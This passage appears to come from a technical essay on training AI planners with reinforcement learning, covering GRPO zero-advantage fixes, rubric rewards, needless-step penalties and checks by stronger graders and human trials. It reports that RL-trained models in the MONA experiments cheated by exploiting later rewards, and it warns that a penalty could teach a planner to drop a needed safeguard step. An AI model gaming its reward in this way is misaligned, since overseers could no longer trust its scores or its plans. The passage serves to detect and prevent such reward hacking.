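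Adding a correct worked solution to every group of attempts did work. If all of a model's own attempts fail and get the same reward, every advantage is zero and GRPO provides no learning signal. The added solution gets a higher reward, so the advantages are no longer zero. The best model then got 99.3% right on the problems it had previously answered only with "Unknown". This method is hard to use for planners, because a task has no single correct plan to add. But rubrics make identical rewards less likely, since eight plans will seldom all satisfy the same number of items.

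Larger models might do better, since the ones tested had at most three billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues give no figures for the failed attempts. But the problems were much easier to mark than plans, because rules could check the steps. If process rewards are hard to design for those problems, quick success is unlikely with plan steps such as "first find the bottleneck".

In the MONA experiments, the models trained by ordinary reinforcement learning also received a reward for the first step, and they still cheated. A process reward doesn't stop a model from exploiting later rewards if those rewards still count towards the earlier steps.

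### Checks during training

A trainer should have a stronger grader score a sample of plans at regular intervals, and should never use those scores as rewards. The trainer should compare the scores for each guideline separately, because the total can rise while the score for efficiency falls. The stronger grader should also say which plans it prefers overall, without the rubric, since Claude's preferences revealed a problem that was not visible in the rubric scores. For the most capable models there is no stronger grader, and Goel and colleagues say that human experts would have to do this work.

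The reward also needs a penalty for needless steps, for example

reward = (share of rubric items satisfied) − 0.02 × (number of needless steps).

With ten rubric items, five needless steps would lower the score as much as one missed item. Asking the grader to count needless steps is risky, because reward models did little better than chance on redundant breakdowns. The trainer could instead remove each step in turn and check whether the plan still passes every rubric item. But like action elimination, this would flag the booking freeze as needless if the rubric doesn't mention lost bookings, and the planner would learn to leave it out. Someone who knows the work should therefore check which steps the penalty removes most often.

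Finally, someone should carry out a sample of the plans, preferably along with plans from the untrained model, using the same executor for both. This is easy for web research, but research projects take so much work that a trainer can't expect a precise comparison. Reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70% would take about 90 plans from each model, or more than 18,000 hours at the 103 hours per project that researchers spent in the ideation study. A small sample can still reveal a common fault. If a fifth of the plans contain the same fatal mistake, a random sample of ten has about an 89% chance of including at least one plan with that mistake.

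Using these results to correct the rubric is safer than feeding them directly into the reward. If a trial at the clinic loses a booking, the manager can work out why and add "no booking may get lost between the export and Monday morning" to the rubric. The next round of training then rewards plans that handle late bookings in any way the grader can recognise as adequate.
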